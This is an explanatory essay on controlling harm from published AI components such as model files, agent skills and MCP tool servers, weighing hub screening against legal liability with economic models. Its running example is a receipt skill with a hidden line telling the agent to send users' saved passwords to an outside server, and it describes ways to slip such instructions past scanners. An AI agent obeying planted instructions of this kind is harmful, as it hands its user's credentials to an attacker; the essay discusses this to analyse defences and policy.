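# Screening AI components before release or punishing harm afterward

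## AI components, the stores that carry them, and two ways to control harm

AI components are parts that one party publishes and others build into their AI systems. Some are trained models, and others are made for AI agents, programs in which a language model plans a task and carries it out by running commands and calling other software. People find components on hubs, sites that host or list them for outside publishers. Hugging Face says its hub has more than 3 million models, 1 million datasets and 2 million small apps, all public.

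Anyone who installs a component trusts its publisher, usually a stranger. The component may steal passwords, contain a flaw that lets an attacker in, or work correctly for a user with bad intentions. Two ways to limit the damage are screening, which means checking a component or its publisher before users can get it, and liability, a legal duty to pay for harm after it happens. Screening delays every harmless publisher and mistakenly rejects some. Liability puts little pressure on a publisher whom victims can't find or who has no money. The question here is when screening controls harm from AI components better than liability does.

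### Four kinds of component

A model file holds the weights, the numbers a neural network learned in training. Developers can use the file to run the model or train it further. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that files in Pickle, the default format for weights in the machine-learning library PyTorch, can run arbitrary code when somebody loads them. A model file can therefore be used to attack a computer before the model has produced any output.

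A plugin is a package of code that adds a function to a host program. An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent loads and acts on with its user's permissions. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* introduced the format in October 2025, and the company made it an open standard two months later. The Agent Skills standard requires the folder to contain a file named SKILL.md with a name, a description and instructions in ordinary language. Because the agent follows the text, a skill can be harmful without containing any code. A sentence telling the agent to copy a file to an outside address may be enough.

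A tool server is a program that an agent calls to use outside services such as a mailbox or a database. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for such connections. A local tool server runs on the user's machine. A remote one runs on its publisher's machine, so the publisher can change what the server does at any time without uploading anything that a hub could check.

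### Publishers, hubs and installers

A publisher may be a company, a university or a hobbyist. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) traces model hubs back to code-sharing sites such as SourceForge (opened in 1999) and GitHub (2008). Some early model hubs were marketplaces, such as Algorithmia, founded in 2013, which took a fee for each query to a model. Much of what hubs carry today is free, so a victim may struggle to find someone able to pay compensation.

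Hubs differ in what they store. ClawHub, the hub for the open-source agent OpenClaw, stores the skill files itself. Skills.sh lists skills stored in GitHub repositories (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026, *Malicious Or Not*). The official MCP Registry, a public list of tool servers, stores only descriptions and leaves the software to package registries such as npm and PyPI. A hub can withdraw files it stores, but it can only remove its listing for files stored elsewhere. Publishers don't need such a hub. GitHub's *gh skill publish* describes a command that releases a skill directly from a repository after checks on names and formatting.

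The other end consists of the developer who builds the component into a system, the firm that runs the finished system, and the people who use it. For a small tool, one person may fill all three roles. Holzbauer and colleagues note that agents might also find skills without a person choosing them, for instance while reading moltbook, a discussion site for bots.

### One agent skill from upload to harm

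Suppose a publisher writes a skill that turns photos of receipts into expense reports, hides a line in it telling the agent to send the user's saved passwords to an outside server, and uploads the skill to ClawHub.

Stores first check the publisher's identity. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, ClawHub confirms that the uploader's access token allows publishing under the chosen owner name. The MCP Registry ties each server's name to a GitHub account or web domain that the publisher controls, as Model Context Protocol explains. These checks stop a stranger from posing as a known company, but they do much less to help a victim find the publisher, because an account under an invented name can pass. Anthropic requires verified contact information for its own directory of skills, plugins and tool servers, which gives a victim or prosecutor a starting point for finding the publisher.

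ClawHub next validates the files, stores the release as pending and runs automated security checks. Until the release passes, nobody can find it in search, install it or download it. It stays unpublished if the scanners find malicious content, or if the checks fail repeatedly or time out. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes the scanners. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, contributes reports on known malicious files, and a scanner from Tencent looks for dangerous patterns in agent instructions. ClawHub's own system, ClawScan, then weighs these signals and examines whether the release's name, description, requested authority and actual content are consistent. For example, a receipt skill that looks for passwords should fail this check.

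A scan may miss the password line if the publisher is careful. ClawScan reads a skill without executing it, according to *Skill Publish*, ClawHub's audit of one skill, so a publisher could leave the line out of the upload and have the skill fetch it from a website later. Anthropic's directory rules forbid hidden or encoded instructions, and they also forbid skills that tell Claude, the company's model, to pull behavioural instructions from outside sources. Because the fetching is itself a violation, the reviewer doesn't have to predict what the website will contain.

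Human review is slower than automated checks but can go deeper. Anthropic asks each developer for a test account with sample data and at least three working examples, so that a reviewer can try the software as a user would. ClawHub uses human review more selectively. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* lists staff review, automated checks, statistical signs of abuse and user reports as ways to decide what needs attention.

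A hub can also impose a waiting period of some days on every new release so that outside researchers can examine it before the public installs it. ClawHub's pending stage, by contrast, ends as soon as the checks do. In its standard automated workflow for plugins, the publisher's wait for publication is limited to 30 minutes by default. Longer waits also delay repairs to components already in use.

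If the receipt skill passes screening, a user can find it, see its audit result and install it, and the software then unpacks the folder into the user's workspace. OpenClaw stresses that passing the audit doesn't guarantee safety. The user can still read the files and decide not to use the skill, and a developer can still restrict what the agent may access. If nobody intervenes, the agent loads the skill and follows the hidden instruction, and the passwords are stolen.

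After release, any signed-in user can report a listing under OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, and ClawHub can hide it, quarantine it or ban the publisher's account. A victim may also sue, but the terms of publication make that harder. Every skill on ClawHub is published under the MIT-0 licence, which lets anyone copy and change it without naming the author, so the copy that caused the harm may not name anyone. OpenClaw also does not support paid skills, so no payment links the victim to the publisher.

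The remaining control is prosecution, which does not depend on a victim with the money to sue because the state brings the case. Steven Shavell points out in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003) that criminal law punishes attempts as well as completed harm. A prosecutor could therefore in principle charge the receipt skill's publisher even if no agent ever sent a password. The prosecutor would still have to find the publisher, who may live in another country.

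### Malicious, faulty and misused components

The receipt skill is deliberately malicious. Holzbauer and colleagues cite reports of real skills that tried to steal private information from Mac users or redirect cryptocurrency. The threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a publisher who planned from the start not to be found. Screening can at least look for malicious content, but the publisher can study the scanner and rewrite the upload until it passes.

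An honest publisher can do harm by mistake. The skill that ClawHub audited in *Skill Publish* helps users publish other skills, and its instructions have the agent put a user-supplied name into a system command. If the agent does not clean that text first, an attacker could supply a "name" that runs as a command. ClawHub marked the skill as suspicious but found no sign that it encouraged malicious behaviour. Hubs mostly leave such flaws alone after release. Under Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, the registry's maintainers remove malware whatever its author intended, but keep servers that are buggy or have security vulnerabilities. OpenClaw sends reports of flaws in a skill's code to the skill's publisher, because ClawHub does not maintain other people's code.

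The publisher of a faulty component usually has no reason to hide and can repair it once told. Having to pay for the harm a component causes could therefore give publishers a reason to test before uploading. It could also lead hobbyists who earn nothing from their work to stop publishing.

A component can also work as its publisher intended and still do harm because a user misuses it. Gorwa and Veale argue that models are harder to govern than ordinary uploads because they are tools, so the same model of hateful speech can be used for research on detecting abuse or for a harassment campaign. Scanning the file cannot show how it will be used. A hub can refuse a whole class of tools, as ClawHub does with face-swapping and other impersonation software, but then honest users lose them too. Shavell considers the same problem with guns. If the state cannot know whether someone carrying a gun will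 threaten others, it may do better to punish those who do than to forbid carrying. This reasoning favours acting against misusers afterwards, but it is weaker where one user can do great damage. Gorwa and Veale warn that someone could connect a generative model to automated systems that spread its output, including synthetic child abuse imagery, across the internet.

### Removal, between the gate and the court

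Shavell classifies legal controls by whether they apply before a dangerous act, after the act whether or not harm follows, or only after harm. Screening applies before the act, while liability, the rules under which a victim may recover losses from the person who caused them, applies only after harm. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) surveys these rules. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), the choice between the two approaches depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay in full, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

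A hub's third tool is removal, which means taking a component down or disabling installed copies after release. Removal follows the publisher's act, but it can happen before anyone is hurt, and it needs no court. Unlike the fines that Shavell places at the middle stage, it mainly affects future installations. In Shavell's simple model, one person chooses one act. People may install a component thousands of times, so a hub that acts on the first victim's report can still protect later users.

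Gorwa and Veale describe how quickly this can happen. In the summer of 2022, the machine-learning researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher retrained an open language model on more than 130 million posts from an extremist section of the forum 4chan. He used the model, GPT-4chan, to run a bot that posted more than 30,000 times on the forum, and he uploaded the model to Hugging Face. Three days after the upload, the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, offered to keep it online if Kilcher added disclaimers and switched off the features that let visitors run it with a click. Staff later blocked access altogether. Nobody had sued, and the company had no content policy that covered the case.

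Such speed comes with few procedural safeguards. A publisher who thinks the MCP Registry's maintainers made a mistake can open an issue on GitHub, and a banned ClawHub publisher can fill in an appeal form. Removal is also incomplete. When the registry's maintainers remove a server, they mark its entry "deleted", but the description stays readable, and other sites that copied it may keep it. Hiding a skill on ClawHub stops new installations, but it cannot recover the passwords that the receipt skill sent away, and by itself it does not affect folders already on users' machines.

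### Public and private gates, and who might pay

Either the state or a private hub can screen products before release. In Shavell's examples the state does it. A restaurant must pass a safety inspection before it opens, and the operator of a nuclear plant needs permission to run it. ClawHub's pending stage and Anthropic's directory review are private, and each hub sets its own standard. Anthropic excludes software that transfers money or serves advertisements, even if a particular product is safe. A restaurant that fails its inspection has no other inspector to try, but a developer whom Anthropic refuses can publish elsewhere.

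Private gatekeepers can also each rely on someone else to screen components. The MCP Registry's maintainers advise users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation" and leave closer checks to the package registries that supply the software and the sites that reuse the MCP Registry's list. A tool server can pass through all of them without anyone examining it closely.

Liability, too, can fall on different parties. Suppose a contractor builds the receipt skill into an assistant for an accounting firm, and the firm's clients lose their passwords. The publisher wrote the harmful line but may be impossible to trace. The hub distributed the skill and could have checked it. The contractor chose the skill and could have read the folder first. The firm decided which accounts the assistant could reach, and is the only party the clients already know.

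## The economic model: when a safety standard beats liability

If the accounting firm's clients win a lawsuit, they recover some of their losses. Economists who study accident law are at least as interested in how the prospect of paying for harm gives people a reason to prevent it. They compare this incentive with a safety standard, a minimum level of precaution that everyone must meet before taking up an activity. A hub that screens components applies such a standard by refusing to publish those that fall short.

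### Four factors

Shavell's four factors also appear in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). It mathematically models knowledge of the risk, ability to pay and the chance of a lawsuit, but not the fourth factor, administrative cost.

Someone cutting down a tree in his backyard knows more about that tree than any government office does, so it makes sense to let him decide how careful to be and make him pay if he crushes the neighbour's garage. An authority can fairly easily learn how to pasteurise milk safely, so a safety standard makes more sense there. Knowledge about AI components is split between publishers and hubs. A publisher knows what its code is for and where it is fragile, while a hub sees uploads from thousands of publishers and may notice an attack technique that none of them has heard of.

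Liability deters less when people can cause more harm than they can pay for, or when they are unlikely to be sued. Victims may not know who harmed them, or may each lose too little to bother suing. Neither problem weakens a safety standard, because an authority can check compliance before anyone is hurt.

Liability tends to have lower administrative costs because courts deal only with accidents that happen, while a regulator must also check people who would never have caused one. Shavell (2011), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, adds that courts should therefore examine behaviour in more detail than regulators do. For example, an investigator could spend a week on the one skill that stole passwords, but a hub could not do that for every upload.

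### The model

Each party in Shavell's model chooses how many dollars, x, to spend on care. Care lowers p(x), the probability of an accident, and each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. An accident causes h dollars of harm. The value of h differs between parties, and each party knows its own.

Society wants the sum of the two costs, care and expected harm, to be as small as possible:

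x + p(x)·h

The ideal amount of care, x*(h), is where one more dollar spent on care would prevent one dollar of expected harm. It rises with h, so more dangerous parties should take more care.

Liability gives the party a different sum to minimise. Let q be the probability that a victim sues once harm has happened, and y the party's assets. A party that loses a lawsuit pays h or everything it owns, whichever is smaller, which Shavell writes as min(h, y). It therefore minimises

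x + p(x)·q·min(h, y)

The party's problem is the same as society's, but with q·min(h, y) in place of h, so the party takes the care that would be right for a less harmful activity. For example, a party that could do $100,000 of harm, but has $30,000 in assets and a 50% chance of being sued, takes the care that would be right if it could do only $15,000 of harm.

The regulator's difficulty is ignorance. It knows how harm varies across the whole population but cannot tell which party is which, so it must set one standard, s, for all of them. Everyone who meets the standard then has the same accident probability, p(s). Since that probability is common to all, only average harm, E(h), affects the regulator's choice, and it minimises

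s + p(s)·E(h)

The best uniform standard is therefore the level of care that would be ideal for a party posing average harm. It requires too much care from less dangerous parties and too little from more dangerous ones.

Under liability, everyone may take too little care, but parties who could do more harm still take more care, until the possible harm exceeds their assets. A single safety standard suits the average party, but it requires too much care from less dangerous parties and too little from more dangerous ones. Shavell proves that the standard is better when the probability of being sued (q) or the party's assets (y) are low enough, or when parties differ little in the harm they could do.

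### A numerical example

Shavell considers a case where harm is equally likely to be any multiple of $1,000 from $10,000 to $100,000, and a party that spends x dollars on care has an accident probability of p(x) = e^(−0.1x). Every extra $10 of care then cuts the probability by about 63%. Ideal care is 10·ln(0.1·h), where h is the harm and ln is the natural logarithm. This is $69.08 for the least dangerous party and $92.10 for the most dangerous. Average harm is $55,000, so the best uniform standard is 10·ln(5,500), or $86.12.

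The table gives the average cost per party (care plus expected harm), recomputed from these formulas. If every party took ideal care, the average would be $94.62.

| Assets and chance of a lawsuit | Liability alone | Standard of $86.12 alone | Both, with the best standard for joint use |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | $94.73 | $96.13 | $94.73 (standard of $70) |
| $70,000 and 65% | $96.17 | $96.13 | $96.04 (standard of $76) |
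| $60,000 and 50% | $99.44 | $96.13 | $96.13 (standard of $86.12) |

Shavell reports that liability costs less than the standard in the top two rows and more in the bottom row. The recomputed figures match except in the middle row, where the standard costs a few cents less. So in this example, the cheaper option switches at around $70,000 and 65%.

Under joint use, parties must meet a standard and also pay for any harm they cause. Where liability works fairly well, the best standard falls, because lawsuits already push the more dangerous parties to take more care than the standard requires. A $70 standard affects only parties that could do less than about $13,000 of harm, and a $76 standard affects only those that could do less than about $31,000. When parties have $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of being sued, the best standard stays at $86.12. Lawsuits then leave everyone so far short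 of ideal care that a lower standard would add more in accident losses than it saved on precautions. No party would spend $86.12 for fear of a lawsuit, so adding liability changes nothing.

The gains from joint use are small here. It saves a tenth of a cent per party over liability alone with assets of $80,000, and 13 cents with $70,000. These figures leave out the cost of checking compliance, as does Shavell's formal model. He estimates that about 0.03% of parties have an accident and that each accident costs the legal system about $200, or six cents per party. A one-dollar inspection would cost more than joint use saves in either case, but it would still be worthwhile with $60,000 and 50%, where the standard saves more than $3 per party.

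A regulator can improve on a uniform standard if it can sort parties even roughly by the harm they would cause. Suppose it could tell which ones would cause $55,000 of harm or less, and set one standard for them and another for the rest. The average cost would fall from $96.13 to $95.19, which removes about three fifths of the avoidable cost of a uniform standard. Hubs can do some sorting by the access a component requests. A tool server that can read a mailbox requests much more access than a skill that reformats text, so a hub could demand more from the tool server's publisher.

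Shavell also considers harm with two parts, one that only the party knows and one, common to all parties, that only the authority knows. With $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of a lawsuit, liability alone still costs less than a standard alone. But the best standard to combine with liability is $81 when the common danger is $20,000, $70 when it is $10,000, and zero when there is none. For a hub, the common danger might be a new way of hiding instructions in skills, and the example suggests tightening checks when one appears. Shavell assumes that the danger is too complex or technical for the authority to explain to the parties. A hub often can explain it, and honest publishers could then respond without a stricter check.

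### Publishers who cannot pay

Economists call a party judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that under strict liability, which makes injurers pay however careful they were, a party with few enough assets takes no care. Judgment-proof parties also take up dangerous activities too readily. An electric company with $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because $100 million is the most it can lose.

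Under the formula from Shavell's example, liability would lead an anonymous publisher with $1,000 and a 1% chance of being sued to spend nothing on care. Any harm in the example exceeds $1,000, so the publisher's expected payment if harm occurs, q·min(h, y), is always 0.01 × $1,000 = $10. The care that liability induces is therefore 10·ln(0.1 × 10) = 0. The first dollar spent on care would save at most a dollar in expected payments, and each later dollar would save less.

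Fixing only one of the two problems still leaves spending on care far below the ideal $86.12. If victims always sued, the publisher with $1,000 would spend $46.05. A rich publisher who could do $55,000 of harm but faced only a 1% chance of a lawsuit would spend $40.07. The chance of an accident is 1% at $46.05, compared with 0.018% at the ideal level.

The formula in this example makes an accident certain when nobody takes precautions, so the average party would do $55,000 of harm, compared with a total cost of $96.13 under the standard. Few real components are certain to do harm if their publishers are careless, so the size of that gap is an artefact of the formula. The result that publishers take no care under liability is more robust, because it holds whenever a publisher's expected payment is so small that even the first dollar of testing costs more than it saves.

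The negligence rule, under which an injurer pays only if he took too little care, reduces the problem for people of moderate means. Proper care then removes their liability entirely instead of only making an accident less likely, so they gain more from taking it. Under negligence, a party that could do $55,000 of harm and is sure to be sued takes ideal care once its assets are a little over $20,200. Under strict liability, the same party would spend only about $76 on care. The negligence rule does not change the behavior of the anonymous publisher, who would rather risk an expected payment of $10 than spend $86.12 on care.

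An insurer could pay for harm that the responsible party cannot, but Shavell finds that judgment-proof parties have little reason to buy insurance. Someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends seven tenths of the premium on losses that he would otherwise never have borne. The state could make insurance compulsory or require a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that such rules may exclude people with few assets whose activities are worthwhile. Compulsory insurance also tends to reduce care when the insurer cannot see how careful its customer is. Both objections are serious on a hub where hobbyists give their work away. An insurer would need some way to inspect a skill before pricing the risk, and that inspection is already a form of screening.

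### Higher damages and unequal wealth

Courts can partly make up for victims who do not sue by awarding higher damages to those who do. Schmitz (2000) shows in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* that the best damages equal the harm divided by the probability of a lawsuit, h/q. If the chance of a lawsuit is 50%, damages should be twice the harm. He argues that Shavell's case for using liability and regulation together depends on courts never making this correction. If courts set damages correctly and every injurer has the same wealth, using both cannot improve on the better of the two alone.

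Larger damages help only while the injurer can pay them. By Shavell's figures, when the injurer has $70,000 in assets and a 65% chance of being sued, dividing damages by 0.65 lowers the cost of liability from $96.17 to $95.56. That is less than the cost of a safety standard, with or without ordinary damages. When the injurer has $60,000 and a 50% chance of being sued, doubling damages lowers the cost only from $99.44 to $98.11, and the standard is still better. For the anonymous publisher, damages would have to be multiplied by 100, so a court would have to demand $5.5 million for $55,000 of harm from someone with $1,000.

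Schmitz then lets injurers' wealth vary. Suppose regulation would be better if all injurers were poor, and liability would be better if all were rich. If enough injurers are poor, using both costs less than using either alone. The standard keeps poor injurers from taking too little care, and the threat of damages leads rich ones to take more care where their activities are more dangerous. The best standard is again lower than it would be without liability.

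Schmitz's assumption that injurers differ in wealth fits model hubs and skill stores better than Shavell's assumption of equal assets, because the publishers include both large companies and students. By Schmitz's reasoning, a hub that screens everyone should still want publishers who can pay to remain liable. He also notes that combining a standard with liability has no advantage if the standard can depend on wealth, because poor injurers would then face only the standard and rich ones only liability. He thinks the law might not tolerate such unequal treatment, but a private hub has more freedom to ask for more evidence from an unknown account than from an established company.

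### When courts are hard to predict

Companies that can pay in full may still choose the wrong level of care, because they do not know what a court will later demand. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, build their case for joint use on this uncertainty instead of on poverty or missing lawsuits. In a 1987 draft of the article, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen write the firm's expected cost under negligence as

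C(x) + A(x)·R(x)

Here C(x) is the cost of care, A(x) is expected harm, and R(x) is the probability that a court will judge the care inadequate.

More care saves the firm money in two ways. It lowers expected harm, but the firm counts that saving only in proportion to R(x), which pushes it towards too little care. It also lowers the chance that a court finds fault and makes the firm pay for the whole harm, which pushes it towards too much. If courts are nearly predictable, a little extra care removes most of the risk of losing, so firms take too much care. If courts are very unpredictable, extra care hardly changes the odds, so firms take too little. The draft gives genetic engineering as an example of great uncertainty and car accidents as an example of little. Agent skills, a format barely a year old, look more like genetic engineering.

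A minimum standard can correct the shortfall, but it can't make overly careful firms less careful. Like Shavell, Kolstad and colleagues conclude that a standard used alongside liability should be set lower than one used alone.

Their proof had a gap. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment under the same title, point out that a firm pays only for accidents in which the court demands more care than the firm took. Courts may demand more care where harm is greater, so those accidents may be more harmful than average, and A(x) would be the wrong figure. The proof works if we also assume that damages equal the harm the firm could have expected beforehand, and that the probability of an accident does not depend on whatever influences the court's view. Schmitz also sees no reason to use liability at all in the model of Kolstad and colleagues, because a standard alone can always produce ideal care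 there.

Unpredictable courts may also discourage people from doing something useful. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that when an activity benefits society more than it rewards the firm, it may be worthwhile to gather information about risk in advance and set standards. Meeting the standard would rule out lawsuits in some situations and reduce penalties in others. Free components fit the condition well because the publisher receives almost none of their value. Whether passing a hub's check should protect a publisher in this way depends partly on who runs the check, which the next section discusses.

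These models all have a single injurer, but several parties could have prevented the receipt skill's theft. In *Least-Cost Avoidance*, Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa study accidents that either of two parties could avoid. They find that placing liability on the party who could avoid the accident more cheaply is not always the best way to prevent it.

### Publishers who mean harm

Shavell's injurer gains nothing from an accident and merely dislikes spending money on precautions, whereas the publisher of the receipt skill wants the harm to happen. If the publisher gains G from a successful theft, liability deters the theft only if the expected payment, q·min(h, y), is at least G. For the anonymous publisher with $1,000 and a 1% chance of a lawsuit, that payment is $10, so any theft worth more than $10 is profitable.

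Prison can deter people who have no money, and Schmitz remarks that it could induce every injurer in his model to take ideal care. But if the authorities find one malicious publisher in a hundred, each publisher will treat prison as a 1% risk.

Malice also damages the case for a standard. Schmitz states the assumption plainly: regulation is impossible unless the authority can verify the level of care. A careless publisher has no reason to disguise a missing test, while a malicious one hides the password line. Screening then becomes a matter of detection, and the model needs two new quantities: d, the probability that a check catches a harmful upload, and c, the cost to the publisher of each attempt. If the publisher can try again under a new name, it pays to keep trying as long as

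(1 − d)·(G − q·min(h, y)) > c

Suppose the theft is worth $500, the expected payment is $10 and each attempt costs $5. A check that catches 90% of harmful uploads does not deter the publisher, because each $5 attempt has an expected return of 0.1 × $490, or $49. To deter the publisher, the check would have to catch about 99%. If each attempt cost $50, perhaps because every account needed a new verified identity, a 90% check would be just enough. This calculation favors the hub because it assumes that the publisher learns nothing from each rejection. A publisher who can see why a scan failed will lower the catch rate, d, with every attempt.

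Verifying a publisher's identity also makes the publisher easier to find, so a hub that does this strengthens both liability and screening. Shavell's model leaves out this connection because it treats q as fixed.

In Shavell's model, every party that meets the standard becomes safer, so society gets something in return for each party's spending. But screening for malicious uploads delays every harmless component and blocks some, without making any of them safer. Its value depends on how common malicious uploads are and how often the check is wrong. A later section gives the calculation for three components.

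### Arguments about AI law

Scholars of AI law disagree about whether to control AI before release or after harm occurs, and their disagreements correspond closely to Shavell's factors. Abiri's *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) considers what he calls risk regulation, in which lawmakers identify measurable dangers and try to reduce them. His leading example is the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems into groups by risk. He thinks this approach works well for preventing crises in areas such as national security and public health, but is a poor way to make people trust the companies whose systems shape public debate.

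He writes about media, but the distinction also applies to components, because an authority can set a sensible standard only for a danger it can recognise and measure. It can do this for stolen passwords and files that run hidden code, but mostly not for misuse of a model like GPT-4chan.

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that researchers and lawmakers have concentrated on prevention and neglected what happens after harm. She writes that some harms appear only once people use a system, and that nobody can reliably estimate their probability in advance. In Shavell's terms, the regulator cannot work out the average harm that a standard should reflect. Liability has an advantage here because a court needs to measure only the harm that has already occurred. The advantage is larger for compensation than for prevention, because a publisher who also cannot foresee a harm will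 not know which precaution to take, even if he is certain that he would have to pay.

Tran also acknowledges that it is hard to make anyone pay. Victims struggle to show how an opaque system caused their loss, and the firms behind it may be in several countries. She gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from the United States. If the chatbot gives false advice, the company's responsibility is fairly clear, but the law has not settled the responsibility of the model's developer. In the economic model, this means a low q for everyone upstream of the company the patient dealt with.

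She looks to nuclear power, vaccines and other fields for remedies, including strict liability, insurance and shared compensation funds. She does not propose a particular institution because she doubts that rival states would agree on one. A shared fund would let victims of the receipt skill collect compensation without finding the publisher. It would not change the publisher's calculation unless he had to pay into the fund before uploading. A hub would then have to collect the money at the same point where it now runs its checks.

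## Who should hold the gate, and whether passing it should shield from lawsuits

Victims of the receipt skill may never find its publisher, but they can find the hub that listed it. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise people who might prevent misconduct but are not mainly responsible for it or its main beneficiaries. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud are typical cases. They are gatekeepers if they can stop the misconduct by withholding something the wrongdoer needs, as an auditor can withhold a signature or a hub can withhold a listing.

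Kraakman thought this strategy was worth using only when penalties on the wrongdoer fail to deter serious misconduct and the gatekeeper lacks enough reason of its own to prevent it. Anonymous publishers of malicious skills fit the first condition well. Hubs have some reason to keep malware out, since users may leave, but a registry that tells its users to expect almost no moderation is evidently under little pressure to do so.

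He also required that gatekeepers be able to stop wrongdoers at a reasonable cost, whatever alternatives the wrongdoers have. Hubs do worse on this requirement, because a publisher whom ClawHub rejects can release the same skill from a GitHub repository, and an agent will follow it just as readily. Requiring hubs to screen therefore protects only people who get all their components from hubs that screen, unless agent software refuses components from anywhere else.

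### What liability does to a hub

Hua and Spier (2024), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, model a platform that connects firms with users and charges firms a price, p, for each interaction. Each firm knows whether it is safe or harmful, but the platform does not. Harmful firms gain more from each interaction than safe ones but are more likely to hurt the user, and the harm they are expected to cause exceeds their gain.

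The platform can keep harmful firms out by raising its price or by auditing. An audit of intensity e detects a harmful firm with probability e, and the platform then blocks it. The cost of auditing, c(e), rises more and more steeply as e approaches 1, so no platform catches every harmful firm. A user who suffers harm d can sue, and the court may make the firm and the platform each pay part of the loss.

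Suppose, as an invented example, that each harmful event at a hub costs a user $1,000. A safe publisher gains $40 per interaction and causes harm 1% of the time, so society gains $30 on average. A harmful publisher gains $58 and causes harm 10% of the time, so society loses $42. One publisher in ten is harmful.

If publishers can pay in full for the harm they cause, a harmful one expects to pay $100 in damages for a gain of $58 and stays away, so the hub's own liability is unnecessary. It is also unnecessary when publishers can pay much less. If they can pay $242 per harmful event, expected damages lower the most that a harmful publisher will pay the hub to $33.80, while a safe one will pay up to $37.58. The hub then earns slightly more by charging $37.58 and losing the harmful tenth of its publishers than by charging $33.80 and keeping everyone.

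If publishers can pay only $220, the hub earns more by charging $36 and admitting everyone. With liability of $198 or more per harmful event, it earns more by raising its price to $37.80, which only safe publishers accept.

If publishers can pay less than $200 after an accident, no price can keep out the harmful ones without also keeping out the safe ones, because the harmful ones are willing to pay a higher price. The threshold is the difference in gains between harmful and safe publishers divided by the difference in their accident probabilities, here $18 / 0.09 = $200. A hub whose publishers can pay less than the threshold has to audit.

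| What publishers can pay per $1,000 of harm | What the hub does without liability | Best liability for the hub |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Charges $40, admits everyone, audits nobody | $820, which makes it audit |
| $220 | Charges $36, admits everyone, audits nobody | At least $198, which makes it raise its price |
| $242 or more | Charges a price that only safe publishers accept | None needed |

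### Why the best liability is less than the full loss

Society should spend more on auditing until the last dollar prevents one dollar of net loss. Hua and Spier write this condition as

c′(e) = λ(θ·d − α)

Here c′(e) is the cost of a little more auditing, λ is the share of harmful publishers, θ is the probability that one of them causes harm, and α is what that publisher gains. With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 0.1 × ($100 − $58), or $4.20.

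The hub's own calculation differs. When it blocks a harmful publisher, it avoids expected damages but loses the publisher's fee. If w is the hub's liability per harmful event, it audits until

c′(e) = λ(θ·w − p)

The hub charges $40 to publishers who can't pay any damages. A hub liable for $400 or less never audits, because each harmful publisher brings in at least as much as it costs the hub. A hub liable for the full $1,000 values auditing at 0.1 × ($100 − $40), or $6.00, which is more than the $4.20 that society gains. The hub's value is higher because blocking a harmful publisher destroys a $58 gain, but the hub loses only the $40 it would have collected. At a liability of $820, the hub also values auditing at $4.20.

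Setting liability too high may do far less harm than setting it too low. Suppose that auditing costs c(e) = 1.05·(−ln(1 − e) − e) dollars per publisher, so that catching half of the harmful publishers costs 20 cents and catching 80% costs 85 cents. The best audit then catches 80%, and full liability pushes the rate to 85%. Society loses $1.69 per publisher with the best liability, $1.73 with full liability and $4.20 with none, including both the cost of audits and the net loss from harmful publishers who slip through. In this example, a legislator who doesn't know the best level of liability would do better to set it too high than too low.

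The conclusion that full liability is excessive also depends on counting the harmful publisher's gain as a benefit to society. That is reasonable for a useful but dangerous tool, but the publisher's gain from the receipt skill is stolen money, and many people would give it no weight. In that case, blocking the publisher gains society the full $100, and a hub that loses a $40 fee for each publisher it blocks audits too little even under full liability. A hub that charges nothing has no fee to lose, so full liability would make it audit exactly the right amount.

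But full liability might force a free hub to close, start charging, or admit only publishers who can pay. In the same example, the hub would owe about $10 in damages per publisher, $9 of it for occasional accidents caused by safe publishers, and it has no revenue to cover this. Hua and Spier rule out this outcome by assuming that interactions are valuable enough to keep the platform profitable.

A nonrefundable application fee charged by the hub can partly substitute for liability. If the audit catches 80% of harmful publishers, a harmful publisher expects to gain only a fifth of $58, or $11.60, by applying. Any fee between $11.60 and $40 then keeps harmful publishers out and still attracts safe ones. Without audits, the fee would have to exceed $58, which no safe publisher would pay. The fee works like the cost per attempt in the previous section, where a malicious publisher kept trying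 under new names.

Auditors also make mistakes. Hua and Spier find that false positives weaken a platform's incentive to audit, because it loses the fee of each safe firm it blocks, and that the best level of liability is therefore the same or higher. This argument doesn't apply to a free hub such as ClawHub, which loses no fee when it rejects a harmless skill. The rejection instead hurts the publisher and the users who would have found the skill useful. Liability could easily make such a hub reject anything doubtful.

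### When users can judge the risk

On a retail platform, unlike in the cases discussed so far, users have a say in each interaction, and buyers who fear harm pay less. Sellers can then pay the platform less, so a lax platform loses money even without a lawsuit.

How far this replaces liability depends on how much of the harm buyers take into account and whether they can see how hard the platform checks. If buyers can see this and sellers can't pay any damages, the best liability in the example, by Hua and Spier's formula, falls from $820 when buyers ignore the harm to $640 when they take half of it into account. It falls to zero once they take more than 82% into account, because the platform then audits too much even without liability. If buyers can't see the platform's effort, the best liability stays at about $796 even when they take all of the harm into account, because the platform saves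 money by auditing less than they expect.

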